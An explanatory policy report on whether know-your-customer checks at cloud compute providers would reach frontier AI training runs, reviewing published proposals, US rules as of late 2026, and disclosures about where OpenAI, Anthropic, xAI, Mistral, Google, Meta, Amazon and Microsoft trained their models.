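# Where frontier AI models are trained, and whether customer checks at cloud providers would reach them

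## The claim behind customer checks at cloud providers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its customers are, keep records about them and report certain cases to the authorities. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. Since 2023, several researchers and Microsoft have proposed a similar duty for firms that supply compute, the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The proposals are aimed at frontier models, those among the most capable of their time. Training one typically takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. A developer can buy the chips and run them itself, or pay another company for access.

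Cloud companies sell that access. The largest owners of data centers, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta, though Meta has mostly used its data centers for its own work. Younger cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks at cloud providers only cover developers who rent computing capacity. If frontier developers mostly rent, and mostly from a few very large firms, a government can learn who is training the most powerful models by regulating perhaps half a dozen companies that already keep careful billing records. The checks would cover far less frontier training if developers mostly own their machines. The case for KYC therefore depends on the premise that most frontier training runs take place on capacity rented from a few hyperscalers. Writers on compute policy tend to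 state this premise in passing, although it combines several claims.

### What a provider would have to do

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a detailed scheme for customer checks to the US government. It would affect only customers whose chips reach a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations performed. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. At the time, this would have covered only a handful of models. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and reasoned that anyone operating on that scale could handle some paperwork.

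A provider can apply the threshold without looking at anyone's code or data. It bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it has rented out, so it can convert the bill into a number of operations. Orders of this size usually go through a sales team well in advance, so the provider often knows from the start that a customer will cross the threshold. For customers whose use grows toward it over time, Egan and Heim propose warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would then check the customer before they cross it, and cut them off if the checks were not done in time. Egan and Heim expect few such cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or clearly more than the threshold.

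They acknowledge a weakness in the meter. It counts all the compute a customer uses, and developing a model, including experiments, can take two to four times the compute of the final training run. It also does not cleanly separate training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. A customer could therefore exceed the threshold without training any single model above it.

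Under the proposal, once a customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects much of the same information a bank would: company name, proof of incorporation, directors, tax number, and the identity of every beneficial owner. The proposal uses the US definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider checks these details against government registries, asks in broad terms what the compute is for, and, where relevant, looks into anyone the customer sublets it to. It keeps records of refusals as well as sales, and reports customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government. Some of the suggested warning signs come from export controls, such as being on the US Entity List of restricted foreign parties. Others would apply to any customer, such as unclear funding or a request for far more compute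 than the current best models need.

Customers will try to get around the checks. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split their deposits, a practice called structuring. A developer could split a project across accounts or providers in the same way. A single provider can look for one entity posing as several. But catching a customer who spreads the work over five providers requires those five to share information, and Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so. The number of providers therefore affects whether the checks work at all, as well as how much they cost.

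A cloud provider can switch off a customer's access to chips, which gives governments a point of control that they lack once an exporter has sold the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea and gives compute providers four roles: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against them. The paper favors using providers as intermediaries because, it argues, governments otherwise depend on what AI companies choose to report about themselves, and those companies have growing incentives to slant their reports.

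### How the proposals word the premise

Egan and Heim write that AI needs so much compute that running one's own data centers is "impractical for most AI designers and operators." On that basis, they argue for regulating AI through cloud companies.

The statement is surely true of most AI companies, but it is weak evidence about where frontier models are trained. A firm that adapts a small model for hospital paperwork would be foolish to build a data center. The threshold is meant to exclude such firms. It covers only the few developers with the most money and the steadiest need for chips, for whom owning a data center is less impractical than for anyone else. The passage gives no reason to think that what is true of most AI companies is also true of these developers.

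The paper acknowledges part of the problem in a short box on terminology. It says that compute providers are cloud companies in most cases, but leaves the scheme "open to the possibility" of capturing in-house capacity, meaning chips that a developer or its parent company owns and operates. Large technology companies might then have to monitor their own use and keep records in the same way. The paper calls this a matter for further research and says the president would probably need to issue a new order to authorize it.

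Heim and colleagues word the claim differently, writing that the most advanced AI research takes place "at or with these hyperscalers." Their examples of partnership are OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. In these cases, one company supplied the machines and a legally separate one used them. But when Google trains a model on its own machines, there is no outside customer to check. The sentence therefore doesn't show that customer checks would reach all of the most advanced research.

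Their list of nine hyperscalers includes Meta and Apple, whose data centers mainly serve their own companies, along with Oracle and the Chinese firms Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. All frontier research could therefore happen at or with hyperscalers even if nobody rented computing power.

The paper's scheme also covers AI companies that don't rent their compute. It counts any company that mostly supplies itself as a compute provider, and says an AI company should not escape by classing its use as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer. Including in-house capacity may extend the scheme to more training, but for that training the scheme becomes ordinary self-reporting. Identity verification adds nothing when Google's data center staff check that the customer is Google. Records and reports would still provide information, but the company would be reporting on itself, which is the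 arrangement the intermediary was supposed to improve on.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The claim that developers rent their chips fails if most frontier training happens on chips that the developer or its parent owns and operates. "Most" could refer to the number of models or the amount of compute, and the two can give different answers. If six of ten frontier models came from developers who rent and four from companies that own their chips, and each of the four took five times as much compute as each of the six, renters would account for 60% of the models but about 23% of the compute. Counting models is more useful for estimating how many developers a check would reach, but compute is the better measure for someone worried about the largest runs.

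Even if every frontier developer rented its computing capacity, there could still be dozens of suppliers. The claim that few firms supply frontier developers would be false if the largest handful held only a minor share of rented training capacity, or if new suppliers kept entering and winning large contracts. A government could write rules for forty providers as easily as for four, but it would have to find them all. Each additional provider would also make it harder to share the information needed to catch customers who split their purchases to avoid checks.

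If the suppliers are instead a few neoclouds, the market is concentrated, but the claim that hyperscalers supply the developers is still false. Evidence that a large share of frontier training runs on machines operated by neoclouds, or by another AI developer with spare chips, would refute that claim. The effect on customer checks would depend on how the rule is drafted. A duty on anyone who rents out enough compute would still cover these suppliers, but a rule built around the names or compliance departments of the biggest clouds would leave them out. Egan and Heim's argument that the burden would be light depends partly on the providers being companies the size of Microsoft and Amazon.

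The remaining claim is that AI developers will keep renting computing power from cloud providers. This matters because a law takes years to write and then stays on the books. Signed contracts for developer-owned chips and working sites that replace rented capacity would be strong evidence against the claim. Announcements are weaker evidence, since companies announce more data centers than they finish. Egan and Heim argue that it is in the US interest for AI developers to keep using the cloud instead of buying their own hardware, which implies that developers could stop renting.

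The premise depends on all of these claims together, so it can fail even if each one is mostly true. For example, if developers rented 65% of frontier training compute and hyperscalers supplied 70% of what they rented, only about 46% of the total would be rented from hyperscalers.

### Who can own what

The words "own" and "rent" also don't distinguish between the separate things a training run needs. These are land and electricity, a building with cooling, chips wired into a network, people and software to operate the machines, and the workload itself (the code and data that produce the model). A different company can control each one, and each company sees a different part of the operation.

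| Layer | Who might hold it | What the holder can see of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Landowner, utility, developer | Electricity drawn by the site |
| Building and cooling | Data center landlord, cloud company, developer | The tenant's name, power and heat by hall |
| Chips and network | Cloud company, leasing company, developer | Number and type of chips, from the purchase order |
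| Operation of the machines | Cloud company, neocloud, developer | Chip-hours, accounts, network traffic |
| Workload | Developer | Model, data and purpose |

The KYC proposals depend on the company that operates the machines, because it can measure customers' use and revoke their access. A landlord could cut the power, but that is a crude remedy, and the landlord could only guess from the electricity bill what the tenant was training. Yet Heim and colleagues define their subject as the legal entities that "own and operate data centers." That phrase doesn't make clear which company has to check the customer when one owns the building, a second owns the chips and a third operates them.

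Here, rented capacity means chips that a separate company owns or operates and that the developer pays to use. A developer that runs its own chips in a leased building has in-house capacity, even though it pays rent. The case is harder to classify when a finance company buys chips and leases them to a developer that operates them alone. The developer is formally renting, but the lessor has no usage data, so it could do little more than check the customer when the lease is signed.

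A build-to-suit campus is a site that a supplier builds for one tenant, who usually takes all of the capacity for years. It has a customer and may have an independent operator, but that operator built the site for the customer and already knows who it is. The identity check therefore adds almost nothing, and any value the scheme has must come from the records and reports. How common each arrangement is at real sites would have to be established from satellite images, permits and leases.

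### Measuring a training run

The unit for the size of a run is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP counts a quantity of work. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip. The two relate as distance does to speed:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

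Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training runs achieve only part of that peak, commonly assumed to be 40%. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s working for 90 days.

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than that amount of computation. Egan and Heim had in mind a starting point around the level of GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the order's threshold. The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, to report its location and computing power. This rule applied whether or not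 they rented the cluster out, so it covered in-house capacity directly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 10^26 remains a common yardstick for frontier training. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, which is why Egan and Heim wanted theirs reviewed regularly.

Counts of hardware use another unit, the H100-equivalent, which converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Nvidia's older A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 989 trillion, so an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100. The conversion makes stocks of chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon roughly comparable, but it ignores memory and networking, which matter a good deal in training, and its results depend on the number format chosen. It also measures how many chips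 a company has, not how it uses them. A firm with a million H100-equivalents may use most of them for inference, so its share of the world's chips may differ from its share of frontier training.

### The law in December 2026

No federal rule in force generally requires American cloud companies to identify their large AI customers. The closest attempt was a January 2024 proposal by the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) that US providers of rented computing infrastructure verify the identity of foreign customers; Executive Order 14110 had added a requirement to report foreign customers who train highly capable models. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) Providers* ends when comments closed on April 29, 2024, and neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal appears to have followed. A narrower rule is binding: the Bureau of Industry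 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To comply, data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. The bureau, which is Commerce's export control agency, had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly give the bureau legal authority over such access. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes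 Remote Access Security Act* (2026). At the end of July the Senate had not yet voted on a companion bill, and the annual defense bill was a possible vehicle, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026); there is no sign that the act has since become law. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

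Like the KYC proposals, the November rule makes data centers look into who is behind a customer, but it covers a very different set of customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at a single data center or across several linked ones. That unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule applies above roughly 760 of them. At 40% of peak, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore reaches customers far below the frontier, but only if their headquarters or parent company is in a country it targets. It doesn't cover a US developer that rents a hundred thousand chips from a US cloud company for its own use,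 and neither would the remote-access bill, which concerns access by foreign persons.

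## What independent developers have disclosed about where their models were trained

The premise that frontier models are trained on rented computers is most likely to hold for developers with no cloud of their own. In the West, four such developers have trained models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX), and the French company Mistral.

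Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips, found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. That finding covers all of the two companies' computing, including inference. Finding out where a particular model was trained requires going through papers, launch posts, interviews and suppliers' advertising for that model.

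### OpenAI, from one cloud to several

For GPT-3, in May 2020, one sentence settles the matter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, says OpenAI trained it on Nvidia V100 chips in "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft." The paper also gives enough detail to work out the size of the run. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

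6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

That is about a three-hundredth of the 10^26 yardstick.

Over the next two years OpenAI and Microsoft jointly designed a supercomputer for OpenAI's work. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 about a year before it released GPT-4, according to the announcement reproduced in TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks*. GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, seven months before its release, as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. GPT-4's technical report doesn't name the host, but OpenAI says on the product page that it trained the model on AI supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

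*Introducing GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's launch post of February 2025, uses the same phrase, with "supercomputers" in the plural. In a customer story, Microsoft describes OpenAI as having several supercomputers, plus smaller groups of chips, in multiple Azure regions. "Azure" therefore identifies the cloud provider but not the building, which is enough for a customer check but not for someone trying to observe the site from outside.

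The evidence for GPT-5 comes from Microsoft, which wrote in an August 2025 post about adding the model to its products that OpenAI had trained it on Azure. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) thanked Microsoft and Nvidia and said that Azure data centers and Nvidia chips (H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s) "underpin" OpenAI's large-scale training infrastructure. That statement describes OpenAI's equipment in general, and would still be true if part of GPT-5.2's training had taken place elsewhere.

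By then OpenAI could have used computing capacity from outside Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity in January 2025, and its remaining right of first refusal that October. Also in January, OpenAI announced Stargate, a program to secure 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. In September 2025, AP's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas* described the flagship site in Abilene and five more that OpenAI planned with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) reports an October deal with the chipmaker AMD for hundreds of thousands of chips across the Stargate sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI also signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026.

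A single supplier might not have been enough for OpenAI because its computing capacity grew so quickly. By OpenAI's own figures, its data center capacity tripled in each of two years, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Much of the growth went to serving users. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training.

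The first frontier run that OpenAI has publicly placed outside Microsoft's cloud appears to be GPT-5.5, released on April 23, 2026. Six days later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said that the model was trained in Abilene, on GB200 systems, and that the site "operates on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure." The GPT-3 paper named the supplier but not the town. Although OpenAI calls Abilene "our flagship Stargate site," if the site runs on Oracle's cloud, Oracle operates the machines and OpenAI is its customer. Oracle is also one of the five hyperscalers, so this run still used a supplier from the group that the premise describes.

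It is less clear where GPT-6 Astra was trained. When OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, the company told reporters that the training run was its largest so far and had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That site may not be Abilene, since two of the five additional Stargate sites announced in 2025 were also in Texas. On March 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training what he expected to be the world's best model at "the first site in Abilene." The tracking page *GPT 6* quotes him and takes this as a reference to GPT-6. His remark fits GPT-5.5 at least as well, because that model came out six weeks later and OpenAI has confirmed training it in Abilene.

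In a post about GPT-5.5, NVIDIA says that it and OpenAI had brought online a cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs, which had already completed several large training runs. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The two statements are compatible if the earlier runs each used part of the cluster. Abilene, run by Oracle, is the most likely host for Astra, but OpenAI does not appear to have publicly linked the model to Oracle by name.

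The chip count is better supported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number and mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The article calls the 100,000 units server racks, which can't be right, because each rack holds 72 GPUs and that many racks would hold 7.2 million. A GB200 GPU has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of peak would pass 10^26 operations in under two weeks. If Oracle is the host, it would almost certainly notice a customer of this size.

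### xAI, from renting to owning

xAI went the other way. In July 2024 Musk wrote on X that the company had contracted for 24,000 H100s from Oracle and had trained Grok 2 on them. The next system would have 100,000 H100s, and xAI would build it itself. Musk's reason was speed. He argued that xAI could catch up only by moving faster than every other AI company, and that with so much riding on the schedule it had to do its own steering.

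xAI built Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The company says the first 100,000 chips were running 122 days after work began, and that it doubled the number in another 92 days. In its February 2025 launch post for Grok 3, xAI said it trained the model on Colossus. Its July 2025 post for Grok 4 describes using the 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward.

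Epoch AI estimates that Colossus and its successor, Colossus 2, held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was most of the 600,000 to 700,000 that xAI used. Epoch lists Oracle as a cloud partner "at least through 2024" and mentions reports of smaller sites in Portland and Georgia that xAI owns or uses.

At 40% of peak, the 24,000 H100s that xAI rented from Oracle would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations and 24 days to reach GPT-4's 2 × 10^25, which is close to the threshold Egan and Heim proposed starting with. A customer check at Oracle would therefore probably have identified xAI in 2024, when it was training Grok 2. The check would have missed the much larger run that followed on Colossus, because xAI was not a cloud customer there. The first version of Colossus could pass 10^26 operations in a month. xAI made this change in well under a year, less time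 than many rules take to go from proposal to enforcement.

It is less clear whether xAI owns all its newer chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a financing vehicle would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and lease them to xAI. xAI would formally be a renter again, though it would still operate the machines. xAI has also agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

### Anthropic and Mistral

Anthropic said in the Claude 3 model card, from March 2024, that it used hardware from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Its summary of the Claude 4 models, from May 2025, lists the same two suppliers. Anthropic did not say in either document how it divided the work between them, but in November 2024 it called Amazon its primary cloud and training partner, which suggests that Amazon had the larger share.

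Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana housed around 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designs, and says that much of Anthropic's compute was there. That would be roughly two-fifths of Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's total compute at that date, 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The remainder consisted of Nvidia chips, more Trainium, and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, at other Amazon and Google sites. It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, on capacity from Amazon, Google or both, but not to infer which campus it used. The inference about Amazon and Google gets weaker for each later model, as Anthropic starts using the capacity it contracted from CoreWeave and xAI in the spring of 2026.

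Anthropic's use of two suppliers hardly matters for applying the threshold, because it is such a large customer. At 40% of peak, Rainier alone could perform 10^26 operations in about six days, so Amazon could apply the threshold without knowing what Anthropic did at Google. Splitting work between providers, which Egan and Heim worried about, helps a developer whose total is only a few times the threshold.

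Mistral is closer to that position. In its December 2025 launch post for Mistral Large 3, the company said it trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, but didn't name a host. Performing 10^26 operations on those chips would take more than two and a half years, so the run must have been far smaller. Reaching the lower threshold of 2 × 10^25 would take a little over six months. At that threshold, whether a check would have reached Mistral depends on how long the run lasted and how much other work the company did with the same provider.

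Mistral disclosed more about the training of Mixtral, an earlier and smaller model. In the January 2024 paper, the researchers thank CoreWeave and the French cloud company Scaleway for technical support during training. Neither is a hyperscaler. Because Mixtral was a modest model, the acknowledgment is weak evidence about frontier training, but it does show that a capable developer could manage without the largest clouds. NVIDIA lists Mistral, Cohere, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab among the developers training on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, but doesn't name the data centers.

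### The runs side by side

In the table, "high" confidence means the developer itself named the supplier or site for the model. "Medium" means only a supplier named the host, or the developer's statement is incomplete but other evidence supplies the rest. "Low" means the host is inferred from where the company was renting at the time. "Not named" means the source in that row doesn't name the host, though another document may. Sources seldom state who owns the chips, so the ownership column is mostly based on who operates them.

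| Model | Release | Host | Owner of the chips | Kind of source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Technical paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | High |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Developer's post, quoted by TechPowerUp | High |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Developer's product page, OpenAI | High |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Developer's post, OpenAI | High |
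| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Supplier's post, Microsoft | Medium |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Microsoft, perhaps with others | Probably Microsoft | Developer's post on its infrastructure in general, OpenAI | Medium |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Not named | Not named | Supplier's post, NVIDIA | High for the chips, none for the host |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Oracle, in Abilene | Probably Oracle | Developer's post, OpenAI | High |
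| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Probably Oracle, in Abilene | Probably Oracle | Press briefing, Axios | Medium |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Amazon and Google | Amazon and Google | Developer's model card | High |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | Amazon and Google | Amazon and Google | Developer's model summary | High |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | Probably Amazon, Google or both | Probably the same | Outside estimate of company-wide use, Epoch AI | Low |
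| Grok 2 | August 2024 | Oracle | Probably Oracle | Musk's post on X | High |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | xAI, in Memphis | xAI | Developer's post | High |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI, in Memphis | Mostly xAI | Developer's post | High |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Not named | Not named | Developer's post | High for the chips, none for the host |

For ten of the 16 models in the table, a first-hand source names the host. According to those sources, eight of the ten were trained on capacity rented from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google, and the other two are xAI's. If the rows with weaker sources are also correct, 12 of the 16 models were trained on rented hyperscaler capacity.

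The count of models supports the premise for independent developers rather well. It could mislead in either direction as an estimate of compute, because it gives GPT-3 the same weight as Astra, whose training run was probably at least hundreds of times larger. The table also leaves out some models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 models. It deliberately excludes companies that train on their own clouds, such as Google.

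### How the disclosures thinned

OpenAI's formal reports became less open with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, describes OpenAI's documentation since then as a more fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

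Three documents that OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra do not say where the model was trained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published alongside the model, has a section on data and training that describes how the company filtered its data and taught the model to reason, but it names no chip, host or site. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, covers the training data. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service only as clouds where customers can use the finished model. A reader who had only these documents might well guess that Microsoft or Amazon hosted the training, but that is probably wrong.

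OpenAI still gave reporters the site and the number of GPUs that same week. The information has moved from the documents that accompany every model to publicity, where a company can choose when to mention it. The April post that placed GPT-5.5 in Abilene argued for building more data centers, and a successful model trained at the flagship site helped that case. A developer with a less flattering story can leave out the host, and there is no standard form on which the omission would show. Silence is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, may have been trained on Azure, in Abilene or somewhere else.

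The term "partnership" also causes confusion, because it can refer to hosting a model rather than training it. Microsoft began hosting Grok models on Azure in May 2025, as GeekWire reported, well after xAI had moved its training to Memphis. A list of cloud partnerships would have included xAI as a Microsoft customer, which in a sense it was, but a regulator would have learned from Microsoft's records about people using Grok and very little about its training.

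Suppliers' posts have different limits as evidence. Microsoft's claim that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on Azure is good evidence that Azure took part, because OpenAI would know if it were false. It is much weaker evidence that no other supplier did. Suppliers also have no reason to advertise a failed run or a customer who left. Their wording can be vague too. In a 2025 post, Microsoft presented a cluster of more than 4,600 GB300 GPUs for OpenAI's "workloads," which can mean training, inference or both. Astra used more than 20 times as many GPUs as that cluster contains.

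Even a complete and accurate list of hosts would cover only the final training runs. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI ran its experiments at Microsoft and its final training at Oracle, the table would list only Oracle. This is less of a problem for the KYC proposals, because experiments also count toward Egan and Heim's threshold and Microsoft would still have to identify OpenAI.

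## Models trained by the companies that own the clouds

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon own more AI chips than any other companies, according to Epoch AI, and all four train their own models. These models are trained on hyperscalers' compute, which fits the premise, but the compute isn't rented, because the developer and the provider are the same company.

The table lists what the four companies have disclosed about some of their larger models in technical reports, model cards (short documents that describe a model) and public statements. A pod is a group of Google's TPU chips that work together as one machine.

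| Model | Announced | Chips | Number | Site or owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | TPU v4 | 6,144 | Google's data center in Oklahoma |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | TPU v4 | "A large fleet" | Google, in several data centers |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | TPU v4 | Several pods of 4,096 | Several data centers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | TPU v5p | Several pods of 8,960 | Several data centers |
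| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | TPU, no generation given | Not named | Not named |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Nvidia H100 | Up to 16,000 | Meta's production clusters |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Nvidia H100 | Cluster of more than 100,000 | Meta's own clusters |
| Nova | December 2024 | Amazon Trainium1, Nvidia A100 and H100 | Not named | Amazon's cloud, no site given |
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | Nvidia H100 | About 15,000 | Not named |

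### What Google discloses

Google's paper on PaLM gives the training run's location and enough detail to estimate its size. The researchers named Oklahoma because they were estimating the run's carbon emissions, which depend on the local electricity supply. The model had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the 10^26 yardstick.

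*Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on the models, is vaguer about quantity, but it states that Gemini Ultra, the largest version, was trained on TPU v4 chips "owned by Google." The first part of the premise depends on who owns the chips, which most developers leave readers to infer.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that Google used "multiple" pods to train the model, but not how many. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak speed of one such pod as 4.1 × 10^18 operations per second. At 40% of peak, two pods would need about 70 days to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the estimate for GPT-4, and almost a year to reach 10^26. Eight pods would pass 10^26 in about three months. The training run could therefore have been above or below the old federal threshold of 10^26 operations.

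The run may have been large, because Google's researchers report that hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. Meta, training Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, had an unexpected interruption about once every three hours. If the two kinds of chip fail at similar rates, Google was using several times as many, but their failure rates may differ.

By November 2025, Google was disclosing even less. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names TPUs as the hardware but doesn't give their generation, number or location. *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* says Google trains its models on "the newest TPU generations," but that doesn't establish which generation Gemini 3 Pro used, since Gemini 2.5 came out in 2025 and used chips from 2023.

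Google very probably still trains its models on its own infrastructure. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that TPUs have powered Gemini "for years," and it would be odd for Google to have trained Gemini 4 elsewhere. The eighth generation has one version for training and another for inference, which might eventually help outsiders estimate how much of Google's capacity goes to each. But a chip's design doesn't always show how it is used. Jouppi and colleagues describe the sixth generation, Trillium, as focused on inference, while Google said in December 2024 that it had trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium.

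In the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores developers on openness, Google argues that publishing the compute for the final training run could give competitors an idea of its methods and help bad actors work out further details. Google withholds exact numbers for training runs that a compute threshold might catch, but gives them for small models that no threshold would catch. *Gemma* (2024), a report on open models that Google built with Gemini research, says the larger model was trained on 4,096 TPU v5e chips and the smaller on 512.

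The Stanford scorers gave Google credit for disclosing its compute provider, which they recorded as a "self-owned cluster." Google's answer was that it trains and serves its models on its own custom accelerators, which identifies who designed the chips but not who owns or operates them. Inferring that Google owns the cluster is safe enough for Gemini, but the same inference could be wrong for other models because outside customers also use Google's accelerators, called TPUs. *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude alongside Gemini among the models trained on them. A customer check at Google could therefore cover Claude and miss Gemini, even if both ran on identical machines at the same site.

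The name of a chip family also doesn't identify the building or its legal owner, which could be Google, a subsidiary, a joint venture or a landlord. A regulator who had to serve a notice on the owner would need property records as well as the model card.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's report on the first Nova models lists the Nvidia machines as P4d and P5 instances, the names under which Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, rents the same machines to customers. The researchers also used SageMaker, an AWS service for training models. They seem to have used much the same systems as a paying customer, so AWS probably has the kind of usage records that a KYC scheme would require. But AWS is part of Amazon, so nobody outside the company has those records. Amazon probably also trained Ergo, the open-weight model it released on December 1, 2026, in its own data centers,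 but that is an inference from how many chips Amazon owns.

Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, an early language model from its in-house AI group, on 15,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, those chips would perform 2 × 10^25 operations in about 39 days and 10^26 in six and a half months. Microsoft's launch post gives the number of chips but not their location. Azure is the natural guess, but Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Nebius, and could train a model on those. Microsoft would then be the customer, and a much smaller company would have to check it.

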